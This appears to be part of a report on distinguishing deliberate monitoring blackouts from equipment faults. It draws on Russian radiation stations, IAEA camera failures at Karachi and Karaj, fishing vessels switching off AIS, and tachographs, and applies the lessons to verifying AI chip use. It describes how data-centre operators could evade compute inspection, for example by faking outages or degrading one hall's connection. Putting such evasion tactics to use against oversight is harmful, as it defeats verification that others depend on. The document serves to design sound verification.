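Russia's other monitoring stations could have provided a better test. If seismic stations on the same connections had kept transmitting, a network fault would be hard to believe. All the publicly reported outages were at radionuclide stations, but reporters were asking about radiation, so outages at other stations may have gone unreported.

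The timing of the outage, soon after the explosion, is stronger evidence of intent than the number of stations. A network fault that occurs once every 20 years has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in the week after an unrelated accident. If a government in Russia's position would cut off its stations one time in ten after such an accident, deliberate silence is about 100 times as likely as the fault. If it would do so one time in a hundred, deliberate silence is still about ten times as likely.

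These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how often the network fails. If several Russian stations lost contact together about once a year, the chance of this happening in that week would be about 1 in 50. Deliberate silence would then be only five times as likely as a fault under the first assumption, and half as likely under the second. The most useful evidence would therefore be the history of simultaneous outages in Russia, which the CTBTO should have in its records.

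### What the predicted plume adds

Zerbo also published a simulation of where the wind would have carried any radioactive particles. Dubna and Kirov went offline just before the particles were likely to reach them, according to The Moscow Times. Zalesovo stopped on the day the simulated plume arrived there, The Fiji Times reported. The two stations that kept working, Ussuriysk and Kamchatka, were outside its path.

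Jeffrey Lewis, a colleague of Dalnoki-Veress, called the pattern "fairly suspicious" because the stations that were down were the ones most likely to detect the plume. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who works closely with the CTBTO, told Bushuev and Lasica that it could indicate a deliberate shutdown.

With only seven stations, however, a match is fairly easy to get by chance. If five random stations went silent, there would be a 29% chance that they included Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo. The order is more informative. Suppose that two random stations failed on the first date and three more on the second. The chance that the first two were Dubna and Kirov, and that the next three included Zalesovo, is:

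(1 / 21) × (3 / 5) = 1 / 35

So the pattern would be at most 35 times as likely under deliberate silence as under random failures. The true ratio is probably lower, because a government hiding the plume might not always produce this pattern. Network faults also follow geography, so one that hit European Russia first and Siberia later would look much the same. Bilibino doesn't fit the pattern. It lies in the Far East, outside the simulated area, so there was little obvious reason to silence it.

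Russia had a plausible motive for disconnecting its stations. The proportions of different isotopes can reveal what kind of device released them and something about its design. All 184 countries that had signed the treaty, including the United States, could see the stations' data. But stations in Mongolia and northern China were well placed to sample the plume, as Meduza notes, so Russia couldn't have hidden everything by disconnecting its own. It could still have denied other countries the earliest samples, which would have contained more of the isotopes that decay within hours or days.

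Russia also released some of this information itself. On August 26, its weather service named four isotopes found in Severodvinsk: strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. Publishing the list seems odd if secrecy was the aim, but Pollack points out that it confirms nuclear fission and isn't enough to establish much else. A government might accept that disclosure and still want to withhold full spectra.

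### What the backfilled data could prove

When Peleduy and Bilibino came back online, they began sending stored data to the CTBTO's technical secretariat, according to an announcement by Zerbo quoted by TASS. Complete records from the outage would be evidence against a power cut or a broken detector and would support Russia's account of a communications problem.

They would fit deliberate disconnection just as well. Anne Pellegrino, another expert at the James Martin Center, thought the stations had probably kept recording without sending the results.

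An inspector also learns less from late data than from prompt data. The network's data carry digital signatures, which would expose later changes if each station signs its spectra as it makes them. But the operator can look at a week of results before deciding which days to send. A signature also can't show that the pump was drawing in outside air, or that the right filter was in front of the detector.

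A partial delivery might be the most revealing outcome. If a station supplied data for every day except those when the plume was passing, a network fault would be a poor explanation, because it should have delayed the data for all days alike. The inspector would then want to know whether the station had ever recorded the missing measurements.

A laboratory could compare the used filter with the backfilled spectrum, provided that the Defence Ministry handed over the right filter. The CTBTO's laboratories already analyse routine samples from all certified stations, and some isotopes last long enough for a late check. Barium-140 has a half-life of about 13 days, so a filter from August 11 would still have more than half of it on August 21. Barium-139, with a half-life of about 83 minutes, would have decayed by then.

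It is not publicly known whether complete data for the critical days ever arrived. The two stations known to have sent their missing data afterwards were the remote ones at Peleduy and Bilibino. The more important stations, Dubna and Kirov, were still disconnected after those two had returned. Krzyzaniak's timeline, which runs until October 10, does not record their return or any delivery of their missing data. Their data may have reached Vienna later without the public finding out, because only countries that signed the treaty have a right to see it.

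Without that data, other evidence was hard to interpret. Norway detected radioactive iodine near the Russian border soon after the explosion, but its stations detect it six to eight times a year. At that rate, there is about a 1 in 8 chance of detecting it in any given week, so the Norwegian authorities couldn't link this detection to Nyonoksa.

### No verdict and no duty to transmit

The CTBTO never publicly accused Russia of switching off the stations. Zerbo declined to speculate about the cause in the email to the *Wall Street Journal*, and later praised the Russian operators for their "excellent cooperation". Meduza, however, says that Zerbo explicitly linked the outages to the explosion. Publishing the simulation drew attention to the timing of the outages, but did not amount to a finding that anyone had tampered with the stations.

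Some later accounts are more definite. Hecla and Kemp state as fact that Russian detectors were "strategically deactivated" along the plume's expected path. But their paper is about the missile, and they mention the stations only in the background section, citing earlier work. Deliberate silence is the most likely explanation, but the public evidence is still circumstantial.

The CTBTO had little power to settle the matter. The treaty can't enter into force until every country on a list of 44 has ratified it, and in 2019 eight had not, including the United States and China. A CTBTO spokesperson told Finnegan that Ryabkov was right and that sharing data was "not binding". The arrangement wasn't wholly informal, though, because Russia had an agreement with the CTBTO about its monitoring facilities, which the CTBTO says took effect in December 2006. Such agreements regulate activities such as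 installing, upgrading and certifying stations.

Russia had no binding duty to transmit the data, so their absence was not in itself a violation, whether a broken router or an order caused it. Russia could give a technical explanation, then a legal one two days after the first became public, without having to prove either. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked about the accident under a convention on early notification. Webb reports that Russia similarly replied that the convention didn't apply, because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

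Russia has shared data in ordinary times without a duty to do so. It withdrew its ratification of the treaty in November 2023, but a year later 32 Russian stations were supplying data, one of them newly in operation, according to Ghana News Agency's *Russia cooperating with nuclear watchdogs despite ban treaty exit*. A voluntary system can therefore work well for years and still leave the operator free to stop sharing when other countries most want the data. Under a binding duty, the CTBTO could at least have demanded the missing spectra and filters by a fixed date, and treated a refusal as a breach without first proving why the stations stopped sending data.

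## Failed and missing cameras in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts civilian uranium or plutonium to weapons. Its agreements bind the countries it inspects, whereas Russia was free to withhold its radiation stations' data. The IAEA has had to deal with broken monitoring devices since at least the 1970s.

IAEA inspectors count and measure nuclear material when they visit a plant, and rely on cameras and seals between visits. A camera over a pond of spent (used) reactor fuel takes pictures at short intervals, and an inspector reviews the film every two or three months. According to the booklet *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983), a country would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into bomb parts, so reviewing the film that often should be soon enough.

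Inspectors use cameras to keep an earlier count valid. If the film shows that nothing has left the pond since the last visit, the old count still holds. The cameras don't measure anything themselves, and the IAEA has acknowledged that film can show a transport cask moving but not how many fuel elements are inside it. Inspectors call an unbroken record of what has happened to the material or equipment they monitor *continuity of knowledge*. A camera failure breaks that record even when the cause is innocent, such as a blown fuse.

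### Suspicion at Karachi

Pakistan bought its Karachi reactor from Canada and completed it in 1972. Staff can refuel it while it runs, so fuel goes in and out more often than at most power reactors, which have to shut down first. The inspectors' accounts were still simple, because all the fuel came from Canada:

fuel imported = fresh fuel in store + fuel in the reactor + spent fuel

*Nuclear Proliferation Today* (Spector, 1984) describes how this changed. Canada stopped supplying fuel in 1976 because Pakistan wouldn't accept inspections of all its nuclear activities. In September 1980 Pakistan announced that it had completed its own fuel plant, which it did not let the IAEA monitor. It could now put undeclared fuel into the reactor, take it out and later extract the plutonium. The equation would still balance, because the undeclared fuel would appear on neither side. An inspector who compares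 chips delivered with chips on site would have the same problem in a country that makes its own chips.

A year later the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected Pakistan of diverting fuel, partly because of a high failure rate of surveillance equipment and problems in accounting for spent fuel. The Christian Science Monitor relayed the story in *US thinks Pakistan using A-power fuel for weapons* (1981).

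The IAEA itself reported something narrower. On November 10, 1981, its head, Sigvard Eklund, spoke at the UN General Assembly's *50th Plenary Meeting* (1981). Eklund said that at a few reactors of the kind that refuel while running, the agency couldn't give the necessary assurance until certain technical measures were in place. Eklund was "not, I repeat not, reporting any diversion or any act of non-compliance", and named no country. Spector identifies the reactor as Karachi and gives the home-made fuel, rather than the cameras, as the agency's reason. (Spector also dates Eklund's report to the IAEA's governing board to October, but Eklund said September.)

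A CIA report from August 20, 1981, makes the IAEA's position sound more serious. According to the summary in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, it mentions an IAEA report that Pakistan "may have diverted plutonium" from Karachi. An earlier confidential report may have said so, but it seems more likely that somebody reworded "we can't rule out diversion" as "Pakistan may have diverted", which is logically close but sounds like an accusation.

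The IAEA's rules have a separate category for what Eklund described. The head of the agency must tell the board promptly if inspectors are "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. The cause could be missing material, or a country turning inspectors away or restricting their equipment. The board may then use any of the sanctions in the agency's statute. According to a later IAEA booklet, such a case goes to the board in the same way as suspected non-compliance, even if the cause is purely technical. A camera failure can therefore have consequences without inspectors having to prove its cause.

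### How often cameras failed anyway

The failures at Karachi are evidence of diversion only if cameras failed less often where nobody was diverting anything. Bulgaria's Kozloduy nuclear plant offers a comparison. In May 1977, unnamed sources in Vienna said that electrical and mechanical faults had plagued the IAEA's cameras there since their installation 15 months earlier. *Safety cameras 'not working'* (The Press, 1977) reports that the cameras covered four strategic points, and that some films were under-exposed or over-exposed and others didn't come out at all. Rudolf Rometsch, who ran the agency's inspections, said he could neither confirm nor deny this.

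One anonymous story can't establish how often equipment failed, but the agency's own records also suggest that its equipment was poor. According to the IAEA's annual report for 1982, its cameras had become significantly more reliable, mainly because of a new repair laboratory and inspectors' efforts to diagnose faults on site. If better repair and diagnosis made that much difference, many of the earlier failures were presumably not deliberate. Inspectors found about 406 discrepancies or anomalies that year, roughly one for every four inspections, and the agency says it explained all of them satisfactorily. According to the 1983 booklet, the usual causes were printing errors, problems of interpretation, measurement errors and instrument failures.

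A hypothetical example shows how much the ordinary camera failure rate matters. Suppose a country diverting fuel would disable a camera in 80% of three-month periods, and an inspector initially puts the chance of diversion at 1%.

| Share of three-month periods in which an honest site's camera fails | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 45% |
| 20% | 4 | 4% |

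The press accounts call the failure rate at Karachi high but give no figure for it or for similar reactors, so readers can't calculate the ratio between the two rates.

The camera failures mattered more in 1981 than they would have in 1979. When Canada supplied all the fuel, an inspector could make up for a broken camera by counting the fuel. Once Pakistan could make its own, a camera was one of the few ways to notice undeclared fuel going in or out.

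### How the Karachi case ended

The IAEA asked Pakistan to accept substantially upgraded monitoring. Negotiations lasted about a year. Spector reports that Pakistan agreed in November 1982 to most of the equipment the agency wanted, and that by March 1983 the agency believed it could monitor the reactor properly again.

The agency's public statements fit this account, although they never name Pakistan. At the UN General Assembly's *71st Plenary Meeting* (1982), Eklund's successor, Hans Blix, said that two cases were awaiting extra equipment and that one was resolved in principle. According to the 1983 booklet, there had only ever been two such cases, and both were resolved. Karachi was almost certainly one of them.

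"Resolved" here meant that inspectors could do their work from then on. New cameras and fuel counters couldn't show what had passed through the reactor since September 1980, and in its annual report for 1982 the agency still said it was "unable to draw conclusions" about the two cases for that year.

Spector could at least estimate an upper limit on any diversion. In normal operation the reactor produced 24 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for three or four weapons. But it had run only intermittently until September 1982, the fuel plant had reportedly made only trivial amounts of fuel, and the existing, imperfect monitoring would have blocked some ways of removing fuel. Spector concluded that Pakistan was unlikely to have diverted enough for more than one or two weapons, if it had diverted any. Although that limit is not reassuring, it is the same kind of estimate as the ceiling on hidden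 computing.

### The missing storage unit at Karaj

The dispute over Iran's Karaj workshop began when a camera failed for an obvious reason. The workshop, west of Tehran, makes parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA had four cameras there to check that Iran wasn't secretly diverting parts.

In February 2021 Iran suspended the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Under a compromise, the IAEA's cameras kept recording, but Iran would withhold the recordings until it got sanctions relief. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*, Iran removed all four cameras from the workshop after an apparent attack there in June. When inspectors saw them on September 4, two were intact, one was badly damaged and one was in pieces. The destroyed camera's storage and recording units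 were not among the pieces.

Iran's atomic energy organisation said "the records were destroyed in the act of sabotage," according to Daily Sabah's *Iran nuclear body denies allegations surrounding missing records* (2021). Iran blamed Israel for the attack and thought the IAEA should protect its members from sabotage instead of blaming Iran. It had also classified the workshop as a crime scene, which kept inspectors from installing new cameras for months.

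When asked in December whether the footage could simply have vanished, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said "we have doubts about that" and called the disappearance "very strange", Business Recorder reported.

Either account could be true. An explosion that wrecks a camera can easily wreck its memory too. But a wrecked memory unit would normally leave some fragments, and the badly damaged camera still had its storage. Iran had the debris for more than two months before inspectors saw it, long enough to remove the unit, though an investigator could also have lost or kept it.

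The missing storage unit probably held less footage than one would expect from the dispute over it. Inspectors had last serviced the cameras in Iran and replaced their storage on May 24. If that included the cameras at Karaj, the lost footage covered about a month from one of four cameras. The storage from the other three went under IAEA seal. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) says the agency "recovered data" from these three, but the passage that the Arms Control Association quotes says only that the agency had the storage and couldn't yet tell whether the data were readable.

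A much longer gap followed because the workshop had no IAEA cameras from late June until mid-December. Finding the missing unit would not have filled this gap. The agency couldn't verify whether production had resumed, and Grossi could only call it "a logical conclusion" that new centrifuges at another site, Fordow, came from Karaj.

Iran allowed the IAEA to install new cameras that December, but the deal didn't address the missing storage, which the two sides still disagreed about on December 18. The new recordings stayed under seal in Iran, so the agency couldn't watch them yet.

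Cameras elsewhere in Iran could stop recording even without an attack, because they needed new memory cards and batteries at least every three months. Iran had not let inspectors in by the due date of August 24. The IAEA said its confidence that it could maintain continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined". On September 12, Iran agreed to the servicing. An operator can thus disable a monitoring device without touching it, by keeping out the people who service it.

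### Measure again, then replace the camera

In 1977, Rometsch described the standard remedy for a failed camera. Inspectors would have to take a complete inventory of the plant's uranium and plutonium, and would probably replace the camera. IAEA sources said that inspectors had already taken such an inventory at Kozloduy the previous October. Rometsch did not say whether anything was missing, but said that the agency had never detected a diversion to military use.

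Inspectors can make up for a camera failure by checking the fuel again, because uranium and plutonium stay where people put them. If all the fuel is still in the pond, nobody has taken any to extract its plutonium, whatever the camera missed. A seal saves inspectors from repeating an earlier measurement, so if it breaks, they measure again and fit a new seal.

At a reactor, the inspectors count the fuel assemblies and then test a random sample with instruments, in case some are dummies. The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a loss big enough for one weapon, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. An assembly from an ordinary power reactor holds at most half of that. Suppose that a pond contains 300 assemblies and two are dummies. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to test 205:

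1 − (95 × 94) / (300 × 299) = 90%

A plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid is harder still. Operators have to stop production and clean out the equipment, often for more than seven to ten days, and most would be reluctant to do this more than once or twice a year. Inspectors use cameras and seals largely to avoid this work.

A new inventory would not have settled the other two disputes. At Karachi, it would have covered only the declared fuel. At Karaj, inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but not parts that had been moved from the workshop to an unknown location.

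### Whether anyone can re-measure computing

Chips are like fuel assemblies in that an inspector can count them again after a gap and check their identities. But a recount would not reveal whether the chips were used during the gap, because computing doesn't consume them. A GPU that spent two days training a secret model looks the same afterwards as one that sat idle.

The nearest equivalent to re-measurement for AI chips is repeating the work. In the earlier case, where a cut cable silenced an eight-chip server for 48 hours, the operator might say that the chips were training a permitted model throughout. The inspector could take a copy of the model saved during that training, repeat the next hour of training on trusted chips with the same data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Different chips may round numbers slightly differently, so the inspector would have to allow small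 mismatches. If the operator had invented five of the 48 hours, repeating ten hours chosen at random would have a 71% chance of catching at least one invented hour. The operator would also have to let someone see the model and the data, which many operators would resist.

Repeating the work can show that it was real, but it can't show that the chips did nothing else. For that, the inspector needs a separate limit on what they could have done:

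unexplained computing = most the chips could have done − declared work that the inspector has confirmed

For the cut cable, that limit was 384 chip-hours, so if the inspector confirmed 350, then 34 would remain unexplained.

Small percentages would matter at a large site. The IAEA's measurements at plants that handle loose material were typically uncertain by about 1%, and 1% of the material at a big plant can be more than enough for a bomb. If every chip at the example site ran all year at the speed assumed earlier, 1% of the computing would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

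The method also fails when an operator says that a server was broken, which is the case that matters most here, because there is no declared work to repeat. Only records made during the gap, such as readings from a power meter or from the clock in the server's security chip, could support the operator's claim, and they would have to survive whatever stopped the attestations.

At Karaj the only copy of the recording was apparently inside the camera, so the explosion that stopped the camera could also have destroyed its record. An inspector of AI chips could require meters to store their readings locally and send an encrypted copy off the site every hour. An explosion would then destroy at most about an hour of readings, and a cut cable would only delay them. If an operator reported both at once, the inspector would have more reason to suspect evasion. To protect the operator's secrets, the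 inspector could hold the copies without the key until both sides agreed to open them.

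## Fishing vessels whose position signals stop

The Karaj workshop and the Russian radiation stations had only a handful of monitoring devices each, too few to show a pattern across many failures. Fishing vessels stop reporting their positions so often that researchers have studied tens of thousands of gaps at once.

The position signals come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts a ship's identity and position to help prevent collisions. Shore stations and satellites also pick up the broadcasts. According to *Gaps*, a guide by Global Fishing Watch, which maps fishing activity, receivers may get thousands of positions from one vessel in a day, but gaps of many hours are also common.

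*Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three basic causes of gaps in ships' position signals: too many ships transmitting in one area, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and deliberate disabling. In crowded waters, messages sent at the same moment interfere with one another. Satellite coverage also varies, because a satellite can receive a ship's signal only while the satellite is overhead. Some vessels carry weaker "Class B" transmitters, which satellites detect less often, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Considerations when using automatic identification system (AIS) data*.

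### Four rules for a suspicious gap

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, produced the first global dataset of suspected AIS disabling by fishing vessels. They started with 28 billion messages from 2017 to 2019, 3.7 billion of them from fishing vessels. Before judging any gap, they worked out how well satellites normally receive signals in each part of the ocean. For every square one degree across (about 110 km at the equator), they calculated:

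reception quality = average number of messages that satellites receive per vessel per day

They made separate maps for strong and weak transmitters, then interpolated between the squares to get a finer grid. A gap had to meet four conditions to count as suspected disabling:

| Condition | Innocent explanation it guards against |
|---|---|
| The gap lasts at least 12 hours | Few satellites overhead at that time of day |
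| It starts more than 50 nautical miles (93 km) from shore | Crowded coastal waters, or a ship leaving the range of shore stations |
| Reception quality there is above 10 positions a day | An area with poor satellite coverage |
| Satellites received at least 14 positions from the ship in the previous 12 hours | A weak transmitter, or temporarily poor reception |

A rough calculation shows how much the last condition adds. If messages arrived independently at an average of 5 every 12 hours, the minimum under the third condition, the chance of receiving none from a working transmitter in a given 12 hours would be about 1 in 150 (e^−5). At an average of 14, it would be about one in a million (e^−14). Real messages arrive in bunches as satellites pass, so empty periods are more common than this.

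None of the four conditions rules out a broken transmitter, though. A transmitter that fails in mid-ocean leaves the same record as one the crew switched off, with many positions followed by none.

### How often the rules are wrong

Welch and colleagues chose their thresholds by testing many combinations on labelled gaps from exactEarth, a satellite company that hadn't supplied the main dataset. Its satellites could presumably detect a ship that was still transmitting when the others missed it, but they couldn't show why a ship had actually gone silent, so the labels are weaker evidence than an inspection on board would be.

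The researchers preferred rules that made few false accusations, even if those rules missed more real cases. Of the gaps that the final version flagged, 86% had the "deliberate" label. It wrongly flagged 3.72% of the other gaps. Its overall score was 0.739 on a measure called F0.5, which gives extra weight to avoiding false accusations. From these figures, we can work out the detection probability, D:

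0.739 = (1.25 × 0.86 × D) / (0.25 × 0.86 + D), so D = 0.47

The rules flagged 47% of the deliberate gaps in the test, so they missed about half. They also flagged 3.72% of the other gaps, which means they were about 13 times as likely to flag a deliberate gap as any other. Of the gaps they flagged, 86% were deliberate, but that share depends on how common deliberate gaps are. These figures imply that roughly a third of the test gaps were deliberate. If only one gap in ten were deliberate, the share among flagged gaps would fall to 59%.

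In some waters, deliberate gaps may well be that rare. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2024), in *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*, found that AIS gaps hid 6% to 19% of fishing vessel activity in that region. They attributed 11% to 16% of the hidden activity to deliberate disabling and most of the rest to technical problems such as poor satellite coverage. The true deliberate share would be higher if the method missed as many cases there as in the earlier test.

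### Where and why crews went silent

The global dataset has 55,368 suspected disabling events by 5,269 vessels from 101 flag states. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in the study area had at least one such event. The events hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the fleet's time at sea. The higher figure amounts to 4.9 million hours. The lower figure caps each event at two weeks, so more than half of the hidden time came from gaps longer than that.

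Four hot spots accounted for 40% of the hidden time: the waters off Argentina (16%), the northwest Pacific (13%), West Africa (8%) and Alaska (3%). To find out what they had in common, Welch and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to distinguish squares of ocean with suspected disabling from squares with fishing but no disabling. The model had eight possible predictors, four about human activity and four about the quality of the fishing grounds. Given one square of each kind, it would score the one with suspected disabling higher about 83% of the time.

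| Type of vessel | Suspected events | Activity hidden | Strongest predictor, with its share of the model's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting longlines | 18,641 | 2.0–4.6% | Distance from shore (33%) |
| Squid jiggers | 16,021 | 5.0–7.2% | Waiting cargo ships (37%) |
| Tuna purse seines | 8,620 | 10.7–20.6% | Distance from pirate attacks (22%) |
| Trawlers | 7,913 | 3.5–5.0% | Chlorophyll, a sign of rich fishing grounds (50%) |

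Refrigerated cargo ships that wait at sea are often there to collect fish from other vessels. These transfers can be legal, but they also let vessels mix illegal catch with legal catch. Disabling of position signals peaked at about 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive economic zones end. A coastal state controls fishing inside its zone. Welch told UC Santa Cruz (2022) that a Korean-flagged vessel might, for example, head towards Argentina and go dark just outside the Argentine zone.

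Many good fishing grounds also lie just outside these boundaries, so gaps could cluster there simply because ships do. The researchers therefore compared each area's share of the gaps with its share of the fishing. Next to the zones of Argentina, Russia and Peru, the share of gaps was higher than the share of fishing. In and around zones that more than one country claims, disabling was twice as common as the amount of fishing would suggest. This is the best evidence against broken transmitters as the main explanation, because transmitters don't fail more often near disputed borders.

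Some of the motives were legal. Tuna vessels went silent near areas with pirates, and trawlers probably wanted to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. The Alaskan hot spot came from American trawlers, which the US government could still follow through a separate, confidential tracking system. A country's reputation was a poor guide to whether its vessels went silent. Disabling position signals hid up to 14% of activity by Spanish vessels and 8% by American ones, compared with 5% by Chinese ones.

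The study could not confirm which events were illegal. Turning off AIS is generally not an offence in itself, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*, and countries often keep their fishing agreements secret. One ship, the *Oyang 77*, disabled its AIS nine times near the Argentine zone before the coast guard caught it fishing illegally inside it. In another case, a crew turned off their ship's transmitter but left one running on the fishing gear, which revealed a meeting with a cargo ship. Both ships had permission to transfer fish in that region.

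More recent work off West Africa suggests that a few ships cause much of the problem. *Now you see them* (Adkins, 2026) describes a study of more than 3,600 "dark journeys" over three years. It attributes 73% of dark journeys to 11 ships, but it is unclear whether the 73% refers to all the journeys or only to the 1,058 made by ships with flags of convenience (registration in another country, often one with weaker oversight).

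Such concentration is ambiguous, because a ship with a bad transmitter would also vanish repeatedly, just as Meta's "lemon" servers failed repeatedly. Location is again more informative. Nearly half of the dark journeys by ships flying flags of convenience began or ended beyond the edge of an economic zone. The researchers recommend boarding the ships that go dark most often and asking for documents, which seems sensible when the evidence can't support an accusation.

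### Looking for silent ships from outside

Radar satellites can detect a ship at night and through cloud, whether or not it is transmitting. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, compared radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions. A ship rarely transmits at the exact moment of an image, so they estimated where it would have been from its positions before and after. They then scored each possible match:

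score = p × L_detect × L_match

Here p measures how likely the ship was to be at that spot, L_detect is the chance that the radar would have captured and detected it, and L_match reflects how well its recorded length fits the image.

In the radar study, between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels had no matching AIS signal. This is far more than the 6% of activity hidden by disabling, because the radar study included ships that never used AIS, some of which weren't required to, and ships whose signals didn't reach a receiver. Welch and colleagues looked at ships that normally transmit, well away from the coast. An undeclared AI chip would resemble a ship that never transmits, since neither would cause a gap.

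Satellite radar also misses some vessels. Paolo and colleagues estimate that it detected more than 95% of vessels over 50 metres long but only around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. The satellites passed over a typical stretch of coast about every six days, so there was only about a 1 in 12 chance of a pass during a 12-hour gap in a vessel's signals.

A ship that appears in satellite images without a matching position signal is weak evidence of wrongdoing. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (2025) used satellite images from 2022 to 2024 and found that 67% of the fishing vessels detected in coastal protected areas were untracked.

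*Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, from the University of Montpellier, reports that about two-thirds of fishing vessels had no position signal, both inside and outside protected areas. The share was 80% in the areas with the strictest rules. The likelihood ratio of a missing signal for ships inside protected areas versus those outside is therefore about 1, or 1.2 for the strictest areas. In *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025) counted an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in well-protected waters, a ninth of the density in unprotected waters.

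The matching can go wrong. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) cautions that estimating a ship's position from its earlier and later messages may mislead when the ship is behaving suspiciously, and that researchers shouldn't call an unmatched detection a dark vessel without documenting their matching method. Other observers can help track ships when AIS signals stop. Unseenlabs, a company that tracks ships by their radio emissions, says it followed a Chinese coast guard vessel through a 45-minute AIS silence, according to Critical Comms' *Space-based RF detection reports hidden vessel activity in disputed waters*.

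In November 2026, University of Oxford researchers reported results from seabirds carrying audio recorders and GPS trackers. *The Birds Are Listening* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that about 32% of the vessel sounds recorded by seven gannets, and 12% of those recorded by four shearwaters, came from ships with no matching AIS signal. Jonathan Rutter, who led the study, said poor satellite reception could explain some of the missing signals. The recordings could show that a ship was there, but not why its signal was missing.

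### Applying the method to chips

An inspector could build the equivalent of a reception map for a data centre by estimating how likely each server is to deliver an attestation on time, given its network connection, chip model, driver version and maintenance schedule. If each hourly report from a working server had an independent 99% chance of arriving, three losses in a row would happen by chance only once in a million. The inspector could then dismiss random message loss after three hours, but not a network fault or a dead server. A reception map does little to help distinguish breakdowns from evasion, which is the harder problem for chips.

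Unlike ship crews, who can't alter satellite coverage, an operator controls its own network and could leave one hall with an unreliable connection so that the inspector learned to disregard gaps there. An agreement could prevent this by requiring a minimum arrival rate in every hall. The estimates would also need regular updates. Global Fishing Watch still uses a reception map that ends in 2020, although reception has improved significantly since then. More ships can now meet the 14-position condition, so the number of suspicious gaps could rise even if crews behave as before.

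The inspector would then ask whether the remaining gaps occur where silence would benefit the operator. Suppose that 20% of the example site's servers have the fast connections that a secret training job would need. Out of 862 outages in a month, about 172 should fall in that group, with a standard deviation of 12. If 240 did, the excess would be nearly six standard deviations. Unlike counting outages, this comparison doesn't require knowing the site's true failure rate. Even if the inspector expected 29 outages a day and the site had 80 genuine ones, about a fifth of them should still fall in that group.

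But the best-connected servers may do the hardest work and fail more often for that reason. The inspector would have to compare servers with similar workloads, as Welch and colleagues compared gaps with fishing activity. An operator might also have a legal reason for secrecy, as the Alaskan trawlers did. Unlike a fishing crew, which can't move the border it wants to cross, an operator who knew about the test could spread false outages evenly across the site.

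The main difference is that anyone with a satellite can look for a silent ship, whereas a picture of a data centre doesn't show which of its 12,500 servers are running. The closest equivalent to radar would be power meters on individual servers, which the inspector could install only with the operator's permission.

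## Tachographs, ankle monitors and smart meters

Fishing crews can often legally switch off their position signals, but truck drivers, people on parole and electricity customers generally can't legally switch off their tachographs, ankle monitors and smart meters. Some would like to, and there are millions of these devices, so the authorities have had to work out what to do when one stops working or reports something odd.

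### Events and faults in a truck's records

European law limits how long truck and bus drivers may drive without rest, and officials enforce the limits with a device called a tachograph. A sensor at the gearbox detects movement. A unit in the cab records speed, distance and time, and stores the driver's activity on a personal smart card.

About six million vehicles had tachographs at the end of 2010, according to the European Commission's *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system* (2011). According to the same document, transport firms have a motive to cheat because staff account for 30% to 40% of their operating costs, so a firm whose drivers skip their rest can undercut honest competitors. Since July 1, 2026, the driving, rest and tachograph rules have also covered vans over 2.5 tonnes on international journeys, according to the European Labour Authority's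 *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), which still governs tachographs in amended form, defines two kinds of abnormal operation. An *event* "may result from a fraud attempt", while a *fault* "may result from an equipment malfunction or failure". A digital tachograph must detect and record both.

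Both definitions use the word "may" because the device can't determine the cause. It can detect that its power failed, but not whether a fuse blew or somebody removed it. The label is a first guess based on the type of signal, and an official still has to find out what happened.

Comparing two sensors gives better evidence. Newer tachographs can check the motion sensor against satellite positions. If the sensor detects no movement while the truck's satellite position changes, the sensor may have broken, or someone may have put a magnet near it. Police organisations told the Commission in 2011 that magnets and similar devices accounted for around 30% of tachograph offences.

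The tachograph must also warn the driver about each event or fault, and it displays the reason for the warning until the driver acknowledges it. This makes it hard for a driver to claim not to have noticed a fault that lasted several days.

### From a remote warning to a workshop test

Officials can query newer tachographs by radio while the truck is moving. The reply includes the latest attempt to breach the device's security, the longest power interruption, any conflict between motion readings, and the dates of the last two calibrations. Under European Union law, officials can use this reply only to help decide which trucks to stop, never to issue automatic fines.

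If a roadside check gives officials reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, they can send the truck to an approved workshop, which tests whether the tachograph works and records correctly and looks for devices that interfere with it. Officials may seize any such devices it finds as evidence. An unusual reading therefore leads to a physical examination before anyone is punished.

To protect drivers' privacy, officials must delete the remote data within three hours unless the data suggest manipulation. If the roadside check doesn't confirm the suspicion, they must delete those data too. Unless the authorities keep separate counts, these deletions erase the evidence of how often the warnings are wrong. The published EU statistics cover offences, not warnings, so they don't give a false-alarm rate either.

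Seals protect the parts that someone could open or disconnect, including the link between the motion sensor and the gearbox. An approved workshop fits the seals, which carry its registered mark. At least every two years, a workshop must inspect the whole installation, including the seals and the tyre size. The tachograph calculates distance from wheel rotation, so tyres of a different size would make it inaccurate even if nobody touched the device.

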